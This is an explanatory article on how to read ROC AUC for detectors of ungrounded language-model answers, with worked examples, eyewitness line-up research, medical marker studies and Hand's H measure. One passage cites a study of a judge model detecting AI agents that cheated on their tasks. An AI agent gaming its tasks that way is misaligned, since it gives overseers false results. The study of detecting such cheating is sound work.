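After squaring, the grounded answer that scored 0.7 has 0.49, which still lies between the second and third ungrounded scores, and all the other scores keep their ranks. The count is therefore still 16 of 20. The ROC curve is also unchanged, except that a threshold of 0.36 now gives the point that 0.6 gave before. Squaring does change the comparison of averages, because the mean ungrounded score rises from 1.7 to 2.5 times the mean grounded score.

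Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves AUC unchanged. Squaring is strictly increasing here only because none of the scores is negative. Bouke's detector can produce scores such as −2.0 and −1.0, and squaring those would reverse their order.

AUC therefore depends only on how the detector's scores rank the answers. As Flach and colleagues note, a score can be an estimated probability or any number that rises and falls with one. The nine answers also show that two sets of scores can have the same AUC but different calibration. If we read the scores as probabilities and add them up, the original scores predict 4.5 ungrounded answers and the squared scores predict 2.85, while the true number is 4.

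The difference matters to a team that uses a fixed threshold. At 0.5, the team would flag five answers using the original scores but only two using the squared scores. If it switched to a detector with the same AUC and kept the old threshold, it could lose more than half its alerts. Howard and colleagues warn that AUC does not indicate which threshold to use.

AUC also doesn't depend on how wide the gaps between scores are. If every ungrounded answer outscores every grounded one, the AUC is 1, whether the closest two scores are 0.51 and 0.49 or 0.9 and 0.1. Janssens (2017), in *A more intuitive interpretation of the area under the ROC curve*, defends the measure by treating the ROC plot as another way of presenting two distributions of risk, one for people with a disease and one for people without it. On this view, AUC describes how well the two distributions separate, which is helpful as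 long as "separate" refers to order.

### What kind of number AUC is

AUC is a share of pairs, so it is on an absolute scale, and we can subtract and average AUCs like any other proportions. If another detector had an AUC of 0.90 on the same nine answers, it would have ordered two more of the 20 pairs correctly.

Equal gains in AUC, the share of correctly ranked pairs, need not mean that training had equal effects or that losses from mistakes fell equally. David Hand argued in 2009 that AUC is "fundamentally incoherent" as a summary of the losses from a classifier's mistakes. He compared it to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres. Flach and colleagues replied that his criticism applies to AUC as a measure of classification performance. They regard AUC as a coherent measure of ranking because the chance that a random positive case ranks ahead of a random negative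 one has the same meaning for every model.

### Judges with only a few grades

Many teams use a language model as the detector and ask it to grade each output. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, tested such a judge on records of AI agents, some of which had cheated on their tasks. They prompted the judge for a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and described four bands, from 0.0–0.1 up to 0.8–1.0. They compared it with a small classifier that can output any value between 0 and 1. On the same 442 records, the classifier had an AUC of 0.965 and the judge had 0.951. Both figures were calculated with the same formula, but a judge that gives only a few distinct scores will create many more ties than the classifier.

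We can see the effect of ties by replacing the nine original scores with three grades: high for 0.6 and above, medium for 0.3 to 0.5, and low for anything less. This puts 14 pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, and leaves five tied. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (14 + 2.5)/20 = 0.825. This is slightly higher than before because the grades turned three wrong pairs and two right ones into ties. Other cut-offs could just as easily have lowered the AUC.

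Counting ties as wrong instead of giving them half credit would lower the score to 0.70, and counting them as right would raise it to 0.95. Half is the credit each tied pair would get on average if we ordered it by a coin toss.

Grades also give the team few thresholds to choose from. Flagging only the answers graded high gives a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.20. Flagging the medium ones too raises these rates to 1.00 and 0.60. Plotting software joins the two points with a straight line, whose midpoint is a true positive rate of 0.875 and a false positive rate of 0.40. The team could reach that midpoint only by flagging all the high answers and a random half of the medium ones.

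Ratings from human graders produce the same kind of curve. *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory* (Mickes, Flowe and Wixted, 2012) describes a study in which radiologists rated mammograms from 1 ("definitely not malignant") to 7 ("definitely malignant"). The researchers first counted only the 7s as positive, then the 6s and 7s, and so on. Seven grades give six thresholds between flagging nobody and flagging everybody.

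A judge that outputs only yes or no has a single usable threshold. If it flags every answer that scored at least 0.5, its true positive rate is 0.75 and its false positive rate is 0.40. Its AUC is then the average of the true positive rate and the share of grounded answers it leaves unflagged, or (0.75 + 0.60)/2 = 0.675. A detector that reports the full scores has an AUC of 0.80, although at a false positive rate of 0.40 it flags the same three ungrounded answers as the judge. Comparing a yes/no judge with a graded detector on AUC can therefore put the judge at a disadvantage just because its output is binary.

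### Common misreadings

Accuracy depends on the threshold, so an AUC of 0.80 does not mean that the detector is right about 80% of answers. In the example, the detector is most accurate at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.6, where it classifies seven of the nine answers correctly (78%). If it flags every answer, it gets only four right (44%).

The AUC also doesn't mean that a flagged answer has an 80% chance of being ungrounded. At a threshold of 0.6, three of the four flagged answers (75%) are ungrounded. At 0.5, three of the five (60%) are. These shares would fall if grounded answers were more common, even if the AUC stayed the same.

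Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, but scores with an AUC of 0.5 can still carry information. For example, a detector might score answers by length on a test where the ungrounded answers are either very long or very short. The ungrounded answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and the grounded answers score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The two long answers outscore all three grounded ones and the two short answers outscore none, so six of the 12 pairs are in the right order and the AUC is exactly 0.5. Yet the distance of each score from 0.5 separates the classes perfectly, since it is at least 0.3 for every ungrounded answer and at most 0.1 for every grounded one. AUC doesn't reflect this because it measures only whether higher scores go with ungrounded answers.

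An AUC clearly below 0.5 means the detector tends to put pairs in the wrong order. Reversing the scores swaps the correctly and wrongly ordered pairs and leaves ties unchanged, so an AUC of 0.20 becomes 0.80. The usual cause is a mistake in the signs or labels. If Bouke had not reversed the sign of the drop in log-probability, the AUC of 0.717 to 0.745 would have been 0.283 to 0.255. Published conventions also differ. Flach and colleagues follow Hand in treating class 0 as the positive class, although a higher score points to class 1.

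A team should decide whether a higher score means grounded or ungrounded before it looks at the test results. If it always reported whichever direction gave the higher ROC AUC, even a random detector would never fall below 0.5.

### How AUC corrected research on police line-ups

Because AUC is calculated across every threshold, it can measure how well a detector ranks cases separately from how readily it flags them. Research on police line-ups shows what can go wrong when a score mixes the two.

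In a line-up, a witness looks for the culprit among photographs of one suspect and several innocent people, called fillers. The witness sees all the photographs together in a *simultaneous* line-up and one at a time in a *sequential* one. Researchers compare the two using staged crimes, so they know whether the suspect is guilty. The hit rate is how often witnesses pick a guilty suspect, and the false alarm rate is how often they pick an innocent suspect. These correspond to a detector's true and false positive rates.

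For decades, researchers judged line-ups by dividing the hit rate by the false alarm rate, which gives the *diagnosticity ratio*. Mickes and colleagues quote these averages from a 2011 review of earlier experiments by Steblay, Dysart and Wells:

| Line-up | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.52 | 0.28 | 1.86 |
| Sequential | 0.44 | 0.15 | 2.93 |

Results like these made the sequential line-up look better and had a large effect on policy. According to Pedersen and colleagues, they shaped US Department of Justice guidelines. *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* (2018) cites a 2013 survey in which 30% of more than 15,000 American law enforcement agencies had switched to sequential line-ups or added them as an option.

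But the ratio also changes with the threshold. Mickes and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary blood test that gives results from 0 to 100:

| Cut-off | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 10.8 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.0 |

The test is the same in all three rows, but its ratio is more than five times as high at the strictest cut-off as at the loosest. Witnesses in the sequential experiments picked suspects less often, whether guilty or innocent, so a higher ratio might only mean that they were more cautious. One hit rate and one false alarm rate per procedure can't show whether the sequential line-up lies on a higher ROC curve, the same curve or a lower one. A team could make the same mistake with a detector if it told a judge to flag an answer only when certain, saw the ratio rise and concluded that the judge had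 become better at telling the two classes apart.

Researchers draw a whole curve by asking witnesses how confident they are and using the ratings as scores. Mickes and colleagues demonstrate the method on an earlier experiment with eight faces in each line-up. Of 600 witnesses who saw a line-up containing the culprit, 54 picked him with at least 90% confidence, a hit rate of 0.09. Of 600 who saw a line-up without him, ten picked somebody that confidently. The experiment had no designated innocent suspect, so they divided the ten by eight to estimate how many witnesses would have picked one. The result is 1.25 out of 600, a false alarm rate of 0.002. These two rates give one point on the curve, and lower confidence cut-offs give the others.

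The ROC curve for a line-up stops early because an innocent suspect in a fair line-up of eight would be chosen only one time in eight, even if every witness picked somebody. Researchers therefore compare the *partial* area under the part of the curve they can observe. Unlike a full AUC, this area does not range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection.

Mickes and colleagues then ran three experiments in which participants watched a simulated laptop theft and saw one of the two kinds of line-up. The ROC curves suggested that the sequential procedure was worse at separating guilty from innocent suspects, the opposite of what the ratio had implied.

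Later evidence mostly supports the same conclusion. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, compare the procedures by their *separation*, d′. Separation is the distance between the mean scores of two classes, measured in standard deviations, assuming both classes follow bell curves with the same spread. Here the classes are guilty and innocent suspects, and the scores are how strongly each suspect matches the witness's memory.

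| Data | d′, simultaneous | d′, sequential |
|---|---|---|
| 348 line-ups by police in Houston | 2.93 | 2.03 |
| Laboratory study with 6,230 participants | 1.96 | 1.69 |

Nobody knew which of the Houston suspects were guilty, so those two values depend on a statistical model, which also estimated that 65% of the suspects were innocent. In the laboratory study, the researchers knew who was guilty, and the simultaneous line-up still performed better. The two procedures had similar false alarm rates in both sets of data, which contradicts the old belief that sequential line-ups protect innocent suspects.

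*Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* (2020) sets out one proposed explanation, that witnesses who see all the faces together can ignore shared features, such as hair colour, and focus on those that distinguish the culprit.

*Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data using a multinomial processing tree* (2023) lists ROC studies in which the simultaneous line-up did better than the alternative and others in which the two were equally good. It adds that the partial area under the ROC curve does not separately account for how often witnesses choose a filler or reject the whole line-up.

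One line-up procedure can also produce a higher curve than another when witnesses' memories are equally strong. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* (2016) reports a simulation of this in which the sequential line-up ended at the first "yes". The curves differed because a witness who says yes too readily will often pick a filler before seeing the culprit's photograph. That stopping rule cannot explain the results from Houston or the large laboratory study, where witnesses saw every photograph even after picking one.

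## Why equal gains in AUC are not equal improvements

A rise in AUC from 0.60 to 0.64 and a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 both put four more pairs in every hundred in the right order. But a team usually wants to know something else, such as how much further apart its detector now places the two classes. Comparing the rises in that sense requires a model of the scores. The usual model, which is also behind the separation, d′, in the line-up studies, gives each class a bell curve of the same width.

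### From separation to AUC

Under this model, d′ fixes the AUC. The derivation has four steps.

1. Draw one ungrounded and one grounded output at random and subtract the grounded score from the ungrounded one. The pair is in the right order if the difference is positive.
2. Measure all scores in units of their common standard deviation, so that the average difference is d′.
3. Each score then has a variance of 1. The variances of independent quantities add, so the difference has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2.
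4. The difference between two independent normal quantities is also normal, and zero lies d′/√2 standard deviations below its average.

Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z. By symmetry, the same share lies above −z, so the share of positive differences is

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

With no separation, this gives Φ(0) = 0.50. A separation of one standard deviation gives Φ(0.71) = 0.76. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive the same formula for medical prediction models, where AUC goes by the name of the c-statistic. Running the formula backwards turns an AUC into a separation:

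| AUC | d′ |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.80 | 1.19 |
| 0.90 | 1.81 |
| 0.95 | 2.33 |
| 0.99 | 3.29 |

Raising AUC from 0.80 to 0.90 takes 0.62 of added separation. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 takes 0.96, although the gain in AUC is less than half as large. The same 0.04 gain from 0.60 to 0.64 takes only 0.15.

AUC rises more slowly as the classes separate because a shift in the scores can correct only pairs that are still in the wrong order. When the classes overlap heavily, many pairs have nearly equal scores, so a small shift corrects many of them. At an AUC of 0.95, few pairs have scores that close, and those still in the wrong order include some where a grounded output scored far above an ungrounded one.

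### Five readings of one rise

The opening example gave three readings of the rise from 0.60 to 0.90, and separation and odds add two more.

| Reading | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the score | 0.90 / 0.60 | How many times as many pairs are in the right order? |
| 4 times the distance above chance | 0.40 / 0.10 | How many times as large is the lead over random scores? |
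| 75% fewer misordered pairs | (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.40 | What share of the ordering mistakes has gone? |
| 5.1 times the separation | 1.812 / 0.358 | How many times as far apart are the mean scores, if the normal model holds? |
| 6 times the odds of correct order | (0.90 / 0.10) / (0.60 / 0.40) | How many times as many right pairs are there for each wrong one? |

All five calculations are correct. A team that incurs a loss for each wrongly ordered pair would want the third, and a researcher who studies how strongly a signal responds to missing support would want the fourth.

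Few people need the first reading, which gives "50% better", because it counts pairs that random scores would also rank correctly. The largest possible percentage gain also depends on the starting AUC. A detector that starts at 0.70 can never become 50% better, because even a perfect AUC of 1 would be an improvement of only 43%.

Two rises in AUC can also rank differently depending on whether we compare the number of pairs corrected or the share of mistakes removed. A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 corrects more pairs than one from 0.95 to 0.99, but it removes 25% of the mistakes, while the rise from 0.95 to 0.99 removes 80%.

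### Moving the zero with the Gini coefficient

Some researchers rescale AUC to the *Gini coefficient*, 2·AUC − 1, so that random scores get zero. It equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. AUCs of 0.60 and 0.90 become 0.20 and 0.80, a ratio of 4, which is the second reading in the table.

Rescaling AUC to 2 × AUC − 1 puts chance-level ranking at zero, but the score's relationship to separation is still curved. The rescaling doubles every difference, so it doesn't change how two differences compare. The step from 0.80 to 0.90 becomes 0.60 to 0.80, and the step from 0.95 to 0.99 becomes 0.90 to 0.98. The first step is 2.5 times as large as the second on either scale, even though it requires a smaller increase in separation under the normal model.

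The same improvement gives a different percentage gain in AUC than in the Gini coefficient, which can mislead a reader who compares papers. Wu and Lee (2014), in *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models*, simulated a disease model before and after adding a new predictor. The same reordering of pairs raised the model's AUC from 0.822 to 0.841, or 2.3%, and its Gini coefficient from 0.644 to 0.683, or 6.1%.

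### Strong predictors that barely move AUC

Medical researchers encountered this flattening when they tried to improve predictions of disease. They added a new *marker*, such as a blood protein, to a model built on established risk factors and judged the marker by the change in AUC. Wu and Lee cite two disappointing results, both for markers strongly associated with the disease being predicted. C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, raised the AUC for cardiovascular disease from 0.72 to 0.74. A score built from 18 genetic variants raised the AUC for type 2 diabetes from 0.900 to 0.901. Cook (2018) writes in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* that results like these led to pessimism about the whole field.

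Part of the explanation is that a marker strongly associated with a disease is not necessarily a good classifier. Medical papers usually report an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of disease multiply for each unit of the marker. Austin and Steyerberg show that, under the normal model with equal spread, d′ is the logarithm of the odds ratio per standard deviation. Even a marker that triples the odds with every standard deviation therefore has a d′ of only 1.10 and, used alone, an AUC of 0.78.

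The baseline also matters. Jeong, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Signed Total Hip–Femoral Neck T-Score Discordance and Prevalent Proximal Femur Fracture*, studied 3,752 hospital patients aged 65 or over, of whom 448 had broken a hip. The marker was the difference between two bone-density readings from the same scan. Each extra unit of difference multiplied the odds of a fracture by 1.65 after adjustment for other risk factors.

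| Baseline model | AUC without marker | AUC with marker | Gain in AUC | Gain in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip bone density only | 0.768 | 0.785 | 0.017 | 0.08 |
| Bone density and 12 other factors | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.005 | 0.03 |

The last column applies the formula to their AUCs. The two gains in d′ are not close to equal, so the curvature does not fully explain why the gains in AUC differ.

#### Why separations do not simply add up

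The rest of the explanation is geometric. Suppose an engineer adds a second signal to a detector, such as how much the model's answer varies when someone asks the same question again. The second signal has a separation of 0.5 on its own and is independent of the first within each class. If we plot the two signals at right angles, the class means lie d′ apart in one direction and 0.5 apart in the other. The best combined score measures along the straight line between the means, so by Pythagoras

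new d′ = √(old d′² + 0.5²)

| AUC before | AUC after | Gain in AUC | Gain in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.638 | 0.138 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.819 | 0.019 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.908 | 0.008 | 0.07 |
| 0.95 | 0.954 | 0.004 | 0.05 |

The same signal adds 14 points of AUC when it is the only information and less than half a point when it is added to a very good detector. Only the square of d′ rises by the same amount, 0.25, in every row. *Novel metrics for evaluating improvement in discrimination* (Pencina and Demler, 2011) shows that the change in AUC depends on the squared separation in a normal model of this kind.

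We can apply this rule to the two disappointing markers, whose gains of 0.02 and 0.001 differ by a factor of twenty. Under the model, a signal with a separation of about 0.38 would produce the first gain and one of about 0.17 the second, so the markers' separations would differ by a factor of little more than two. These figures are rough because the published AUCs are rounded and real markers are rarely independent of the established factors. Kerr, Bansal and Pepe (2012), in *Further Insight Into the Incremental Value of New Markers*, warn that some conclusions from the independent case do not hold more generally.

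Doctors who already have a model with an AUC of 0.900 learn little more about the order of their patients' risks by buying the genetic test, and the small gain for the genetic score correctly reflects this. But it would be a mistake to conclude that genes have little to do with diabetes. Similarly, an engineer who adds a new signal to a strong detector and sees a small gain should not conclude that the signal has little to do with what is being detected.

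### The proposed remedies and their faults

Michael Pencina and colleagues proposed two other measures in 2008 because they were dissatisfied with AUC. Both compare the probabilities that the old and new models predict for the same people.

The *net reclassification improvement* (NRI) sorts people into risk bands, such as low, medium and high, and counts who changes band. In the running case, ungrounded outputs should move up and grounded ones down:

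NRI = (share of ungrounded moving up − share moving down) + (share of grounded moving down − share moving up)

Suppose that 20 of 100 ungrounded outputs move up and 8 move down, while 40 of 400 grounded outputs move down and 24 move up. The NRI is 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16, but the net number of outputs that moved to a better band is 28 of 500, or 5.6%, not 16%. Enserro and Miller (2025), in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, report that readers commonly mistake the NRI for a proportion. The sum can also hide a worse result for one class, since 0.30 and −0.14 also add up to 0.16. The NRI also depends on where researchers draw the bands, so Cook advises fixing them in advance.

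A later version, the *continuous NRI*, avoids bands by counting every increase or decrease in probability, whatever its size. In the second-signal example, adding the signal raises the estimated probability for about 60% of ungrounded outputs and lowers it for about 60% of grounded ones. The continuous NRI is therefore about 0.4 in all four rows of the table, whether the AUC rose by 0.138 or by 0.004. It reflects the strength of the new signal, regardless of how well the detector already performed. Enserro and Miller also cite work in which the continuous NRI was large for a marker that carried no information.

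Two recent medical papers drew different conclusions from similar results. *Association Between Lipid Accumulation Product and Visceral Adiposity Index* (2026), a study of stroke, found that adding the second index left the AUC at 0.801, although the continuous NRI was 0.186 and highly significant. It concluded that the model had not materially improved. *Longitudinal changes and cumulative exposure of cardiometabolic index predict cardiovascular disease risk* (2026) found a gain of 0.007 in the c-statistic, no significant change in the banded NRI and a continuous NRI of 0.274. It concluded that the results support the marker's added value. The first conclusion is safer, because a significant continuous NRI establishes little beyond an association.

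The other proposal, the *integrated discrimination improvement* (IDI), takes account of how far each probability moves by adding the average rise in probability among people with the disease to the average fall among those without it. Ling, Pai and colleagues (2014), in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, give an example in which a second test raises the average probability of infection by 0.17 in infected people and lowers it by 0.07 in uninfected people, for an IDI of 0.24. They then describe the 0.17 as the share of infected patients whose probability increased, but their table shows an increase for 80% of those patients.

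Cook notes that the IDI and the NRI can both change strongly with how common the disease is, and that neither is a *proper* score, meaning one that a forecaster cannot improve on average by reporting anything except the true probabilities. Both can therefore credit a useless marker, often when the models are poorly calibrated. Wu and Lee add that measures of this family can contradict themselves. For example, suppose three models give these probabilities to three ungrounded outputs and agree on all the grounded ones:

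| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Model C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

A, B and C have the same AUC, but by the continuous NRI, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In each comparison, the winner gives a higher probability to two of the three outputs.

Cook first asks whether the new marker improves the *likelihood*, the probability that the model gives to the outcomes that occurred. Jeong and colleagues found that the likelihood improved significantly and the continuous NRI was 0.301, but the gain in AUC ranged from −0.009 to 0.014 in patients held out from fitting. They concluded that the marker has a real association with fractures but adds negligible discrimination.

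### How far to trust the separation scale

Converting AUC to d′ relies on the normal model, so d′ can't be assumed to be the true scale for every AUC. The raw scores don't have to be normally distributed, because order-preserving transformations don't change AUC. The model only requires that some such transformation would give both classes normal distributions with equal spread. A team can check this by applying the inverse of Φ to the true and false positive rates at each threshold and plotting the transformed true positive rates against the transformed false positive rates. If the model holds, the points lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and the line's height above the diagonal is d′.

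Austin and Steyerberg tested how well the normal-distribution formulas predict AUC when their assumptions are only roughly true. Across 1,600 simulated settings with a normally distributed predictor, the predictions were very accurate when the predicted AUC was below about 0.80 to 0.90, and less accurate above that. They also tested the formulas on records of 9,298 heart-attack patients, using age alone to predict death within 30 days. The actual AUC was 0.759. The formula that assumes equal spread predicted 0.790, and the one that allows unequal spread predicted 0.760.

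The normal model needs the most checking at the top of the table, where the curvature is greatest. Suppose instead that the scores in each class are spread evenly over a range of fixed width. If s is the distance between the two means as a share of that width, the AUC is 1 − (1 − s)²/2. Going from 0.80 to 0.90 then takes 0.64 standard deviations of added separation, and going from 0.95 to 0.99 takes slightly less, 0.61. Under the normal model the second step takes more, because bell curves have long tails that leave a few pairs in the wrong order even when the means are far apart. The ratio of the separation at 0.90 to the separation at 0.60 hardly changes, at 5.2 instead of 5.1.

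The same error in AUC also becomes a larger error in d′ as AUC approaches 1. An AUC of 0.60 ± 0.005 corresponds to a d′ between 0.34 and 0.38, while an AUC of 0.99 ± 0.005 corresponds to a d′ between 3.07 and 3.64. A detector that happens to order every pair correctly in a small test would get an infinite d′.

Even if the normal model holds exactly, equal steps in d′ are not equal benefits. Suppose a team sets its threshold so that it flags 5% of grounded outputs:

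| d′ | Ungrounded outputs flagged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 4 | 99% |

Increasing the separation from 1 to 2 catches another 38 of every hundred ungrounded outputs, while increasing it from 3 to 4 catches only 8 more. A researcher may care about the separation, but a team that wants to stop bad answers should care about how many more of them are caught.

### Reading a difference in AUC as a count of pairs

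We can interpret a difference in AUC without assuming a model if we read it as a number of pairs. Wu and Lee object that this is unrealistic in medicine, since patients do not arrive in pairs of one sick and one healthy person. But language models sometimes do produce similar pairs. Suppose a system writes two answers, one grounded and one not, and shows the user whichever has the lower detector score. If these pairs resemble random draws from the two classes, the AUC is the share of users who see the grounded answer. Each rise of 0.04 then means that four more users in every hundred see it. In this setting, equal gains in AUC are equal improvements, and converting them to d′ would obscure that.

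In most other uses, some pairs matter more than others. Zhou, Zhe and colleagues (2021) show in *A relationship between the incremental values of area under the ROC curve* that a change in AUC is a plain average of the changes in separation at every level of risk. They compare two models that predict ovarian failure after childhood cancer treatment, using 875 survivors, 50 of whom had the condition. One model used the radiation dose prescribed for the region of the body, and the other used a costlier estimate of the dose that reached the ovaries. The second model had the lower AUC, 0.94 against 0.96. But 30 of the 37 women it placed in the highest risk group had the condition, compared with six of the 13 women the first model placed there.

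## Error rates, costs and base rates that AUC leaves out

AUC combines a detector's results at every possible threshold, but a team that acts on the scores usually uses only one. Two detectors with the same AUC can therefore suit very different jobs.

### Equal areas under crossing curves

Suppose detector A checks for one reliable sign that an output is ungrounded, such as a quotation that is not in the documents. The sign appears in 60% of ungrounded outputs and 1% of grounded ones. A gives outputs with the sign its highest scores and scores the rest at random. Its ROC curve runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.01, 0.60), then straight to (1, 1).

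Detector B looks for a sign that an output is grounded, such as an answer copied word for word from the documents. The sign appears in 59% of grounded outputs and in no ungrounded ones. B gives outputs with the sign its lowest scores and scores the rest at random. Its ROC curve runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.41, 1), then along the top to (1, 1).

- Area for A: (0.01 × 0.60)/2 + 0.99 × (0.60 + 1)/2 = 0.003 + 0.792 = 0.795
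- Area for B: (0.41 × 1)/2 + 0.59 × 1 = 0.205 + 0.590 = 0.795

| False positive rate | Ungrounded outputs caught by A | Ungrounded outputs caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 64% | 24% |
| 29% | 71% | 71% |
| 41% | 76% | 100% |

A is the better choice if every flag has a serious consequence, such as blocking an answer, because the team then needs a low false positive rate. B is better if every ungrounded answer must be caught. A hospital that now has a person check every answer could use B to skip 59% of the grounded ones without missing any ungrounded ones. With A, it would still have to check every answer to be sure of catching all the ungrounded ones.

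The choice is easier when one curve lies above the other everywhere, because that detector catches more at every false positive rate and has the larger AUC. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argues that crossing curves are likely in practice, since people often compare similar versions of a classifier as they make small improvements to it. He cites a 1998 study by Provost and colleagues, who compared classifiers on ten datasets and found a classifier that was best at every false positive rate on only one of them.

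### How the base rate changes precision

*Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are ungrounded. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs with a base rate of 2%, so 200 are ungrounded and 9,800 are grounded. At a false positive rate of 1%, each detector flags 98 grounded outputs. A also flags 120 ungrounded ones, for a precision of 120/218, or 55%. B flags only about five ungrounded ones, for a precision of about 5%.

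The general rule is simplest in odds:

odds that a flagged output is ungrounded = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [true positive rate / false positive rate]

The second factor is the ratio that line-up researchers call diagnosticity. At this threshold it is 60 for A and 2.4 for B, and 2.4 is the highest B reaches at any threshold.

| Base rate | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 71% |
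| 10% | 87% | 21% |
| 2% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 23% | 1% |

Both detectors have an AUC of 0.795 in every row.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found the same drop in precision in programs that look for false references in scientific papers. About 54% of the references in its main test set were false. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, working without any tools, caught 83.7% of these and wrongly flagged 41.1% of the valid ones, which gives a precision of about 71%. But Kim and colleagues consider 2% a realistic share of false references in conference submissions, and at that base rate GPT-5.1's precision would be 4%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest precision of the independent checkers, but it would reach only about 16%, or roughly five valid references flagged for every false one.

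#### Why AUC stays the same

AUC is the share of pairs, each with one ungrounded and one grounded output, that the score puts in the right order, so it does not depend on how rare either kind is. If we kept only a random 200 of the 9,800 grounded outputs, the base rate would rise from 2% to 50%, but AUC would stay about the same. So would the true and false positive rates, since each is calculated within a single class.

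This is useful when the mix of outputs in a test differs from the mix in real use. Researchers often collect extra ungrounded outputs because a random sample would contain too few to study. Bouke, for example, chose RAGTruth answers so that half contained unsupported material. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), which compares detectors across languages, uses AUC partly because accuracy can be misleading when one class is much more common. If only 2% of outputs are ungrounded, a detector that never flags anything is 98% accurate.

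Another common summary is the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against the true positive rate. This area does change with the base rate, and random scores give an area about equal to it. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tests nine detection methods on models that answer questions about medical images. One method, SelfCheckGPT-NLI, had almost the same precision–recall area on two of the models:

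| Model that gave the answers | Base rate | Precision–recall area | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 76.5% | 0.771 | 0.501 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 57.3% | 0.763 | 0.763 |

On MedGemma-4B, the method's AUC shows that it ranked pairs no better than chance. Its area under the precision–recall curve was high only because most of the answers were wrong.

AUC stays the same only if the outputs within each class stay the same. Kim and colleagues also tested references to papers from 2024 and 2025, which many of the models had not seen in training. GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% because it tended to flag valid references it did not recognise. The valid references had changed, so results from the older papers did not reliably predict performance on the newer ones.

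### Hand's argument about costs

Statisticians already knew that AUC can mislead when ROC curves cross. Hand's more serious objection is that people who use AUC to summarise losses from mistakes are judging each detector by a different standard.

1. Give each kind of mistake a cost. A false alarm costs c and a missed ungrounded output costs 1 − c, where c is between 0 and 1. The two are equally bad when c is 0.5, and a miss is 99 times as bad when c is 0.01.
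2. Write π for the base rate. At any threshold, the average loss per output is c × (1 − π) × (false positive rate) + (1 − c) × π × (1 − true positive rate).
3. For each value of c, use the threshold with the smallest loss. If an output has a probability p of being ungrounded, flagging it risks a loss of c(1 − p) and passing it risks (1 − c)p. The best rule is therefore to flag it when p is greater than c.
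4. People rarely know c exactly, so average the smallest loss over many values of c, giving more weight to the more plausible ones.
5. Now take the weights from the detector's own scores. Pick an output at random and set c to the probability that an output with its score is ungrounded. The average loss is then 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

By the last formula, ranking detectors by AUC on the same set of outputs is the same as ranking them by average loss, with weights that differ from one detector to the next. (If a ROC curve has dents, the formula applies to the area after we replace them with straight lines.) The weights for A and B at a base rate of 2% show the problem.

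| Outputs | Share of all outputs, which is also the weight | Chance of being ungrounded, which is also c | One miss is as bad as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, highest scores | 2.2% | 55% | 0.8 false alarms |
| A, all others | 97.8% | 0.8% | 121 false alarms |
| B, lowest scores | 57.8% | 0% | any number of false alarms |
| B, all others | 42.2% | 4.7% | 20 false alarms |

Both detectors have an average loss of 0.008. But A's average gives almost all its weight to the case where a miss is as bad as 121 false alarms, while B's gives most of its weight to the case where false alarms do no harm. The harm from a missed error depends on the people who rely on the answers, so switching detectors can't change it.

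#### The H measure

Hand's alternative, the *H measure*, uses the same weights for every detector. His default is the curve 6c(1 − c), known as the Beta(2, 2) distribution, which peaks where the two mistakes are equally bad and falls to zero at both extremes. The measure is

H = 1 − (average smallest loss of the detector) / (average smallest loss with uninformative scores)

H is 0 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one. At a base rate of 2%, H is 0.26 for A and 0.004 for B. At a base rate of 50%, B scores slightly higher, with 0.439 to A's 0.435. Hand considers this dependence on the base rate necessary because the losses also depend on the base rate.

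The default weights explain why B does so badly at 2%. B causes smaller losses than A only if a miss is worse than 49 false alarms, and the default puts only about 0.1% of its weight on ratios that high. A hospital that considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore not use the default H to choose between these detectors. Hand recommends that researchers who know something about how bad each kind of error is choose weights to match, and also report the default so that others can compare results. He and Christoforos Anagnostopoulos later revised the default in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012).

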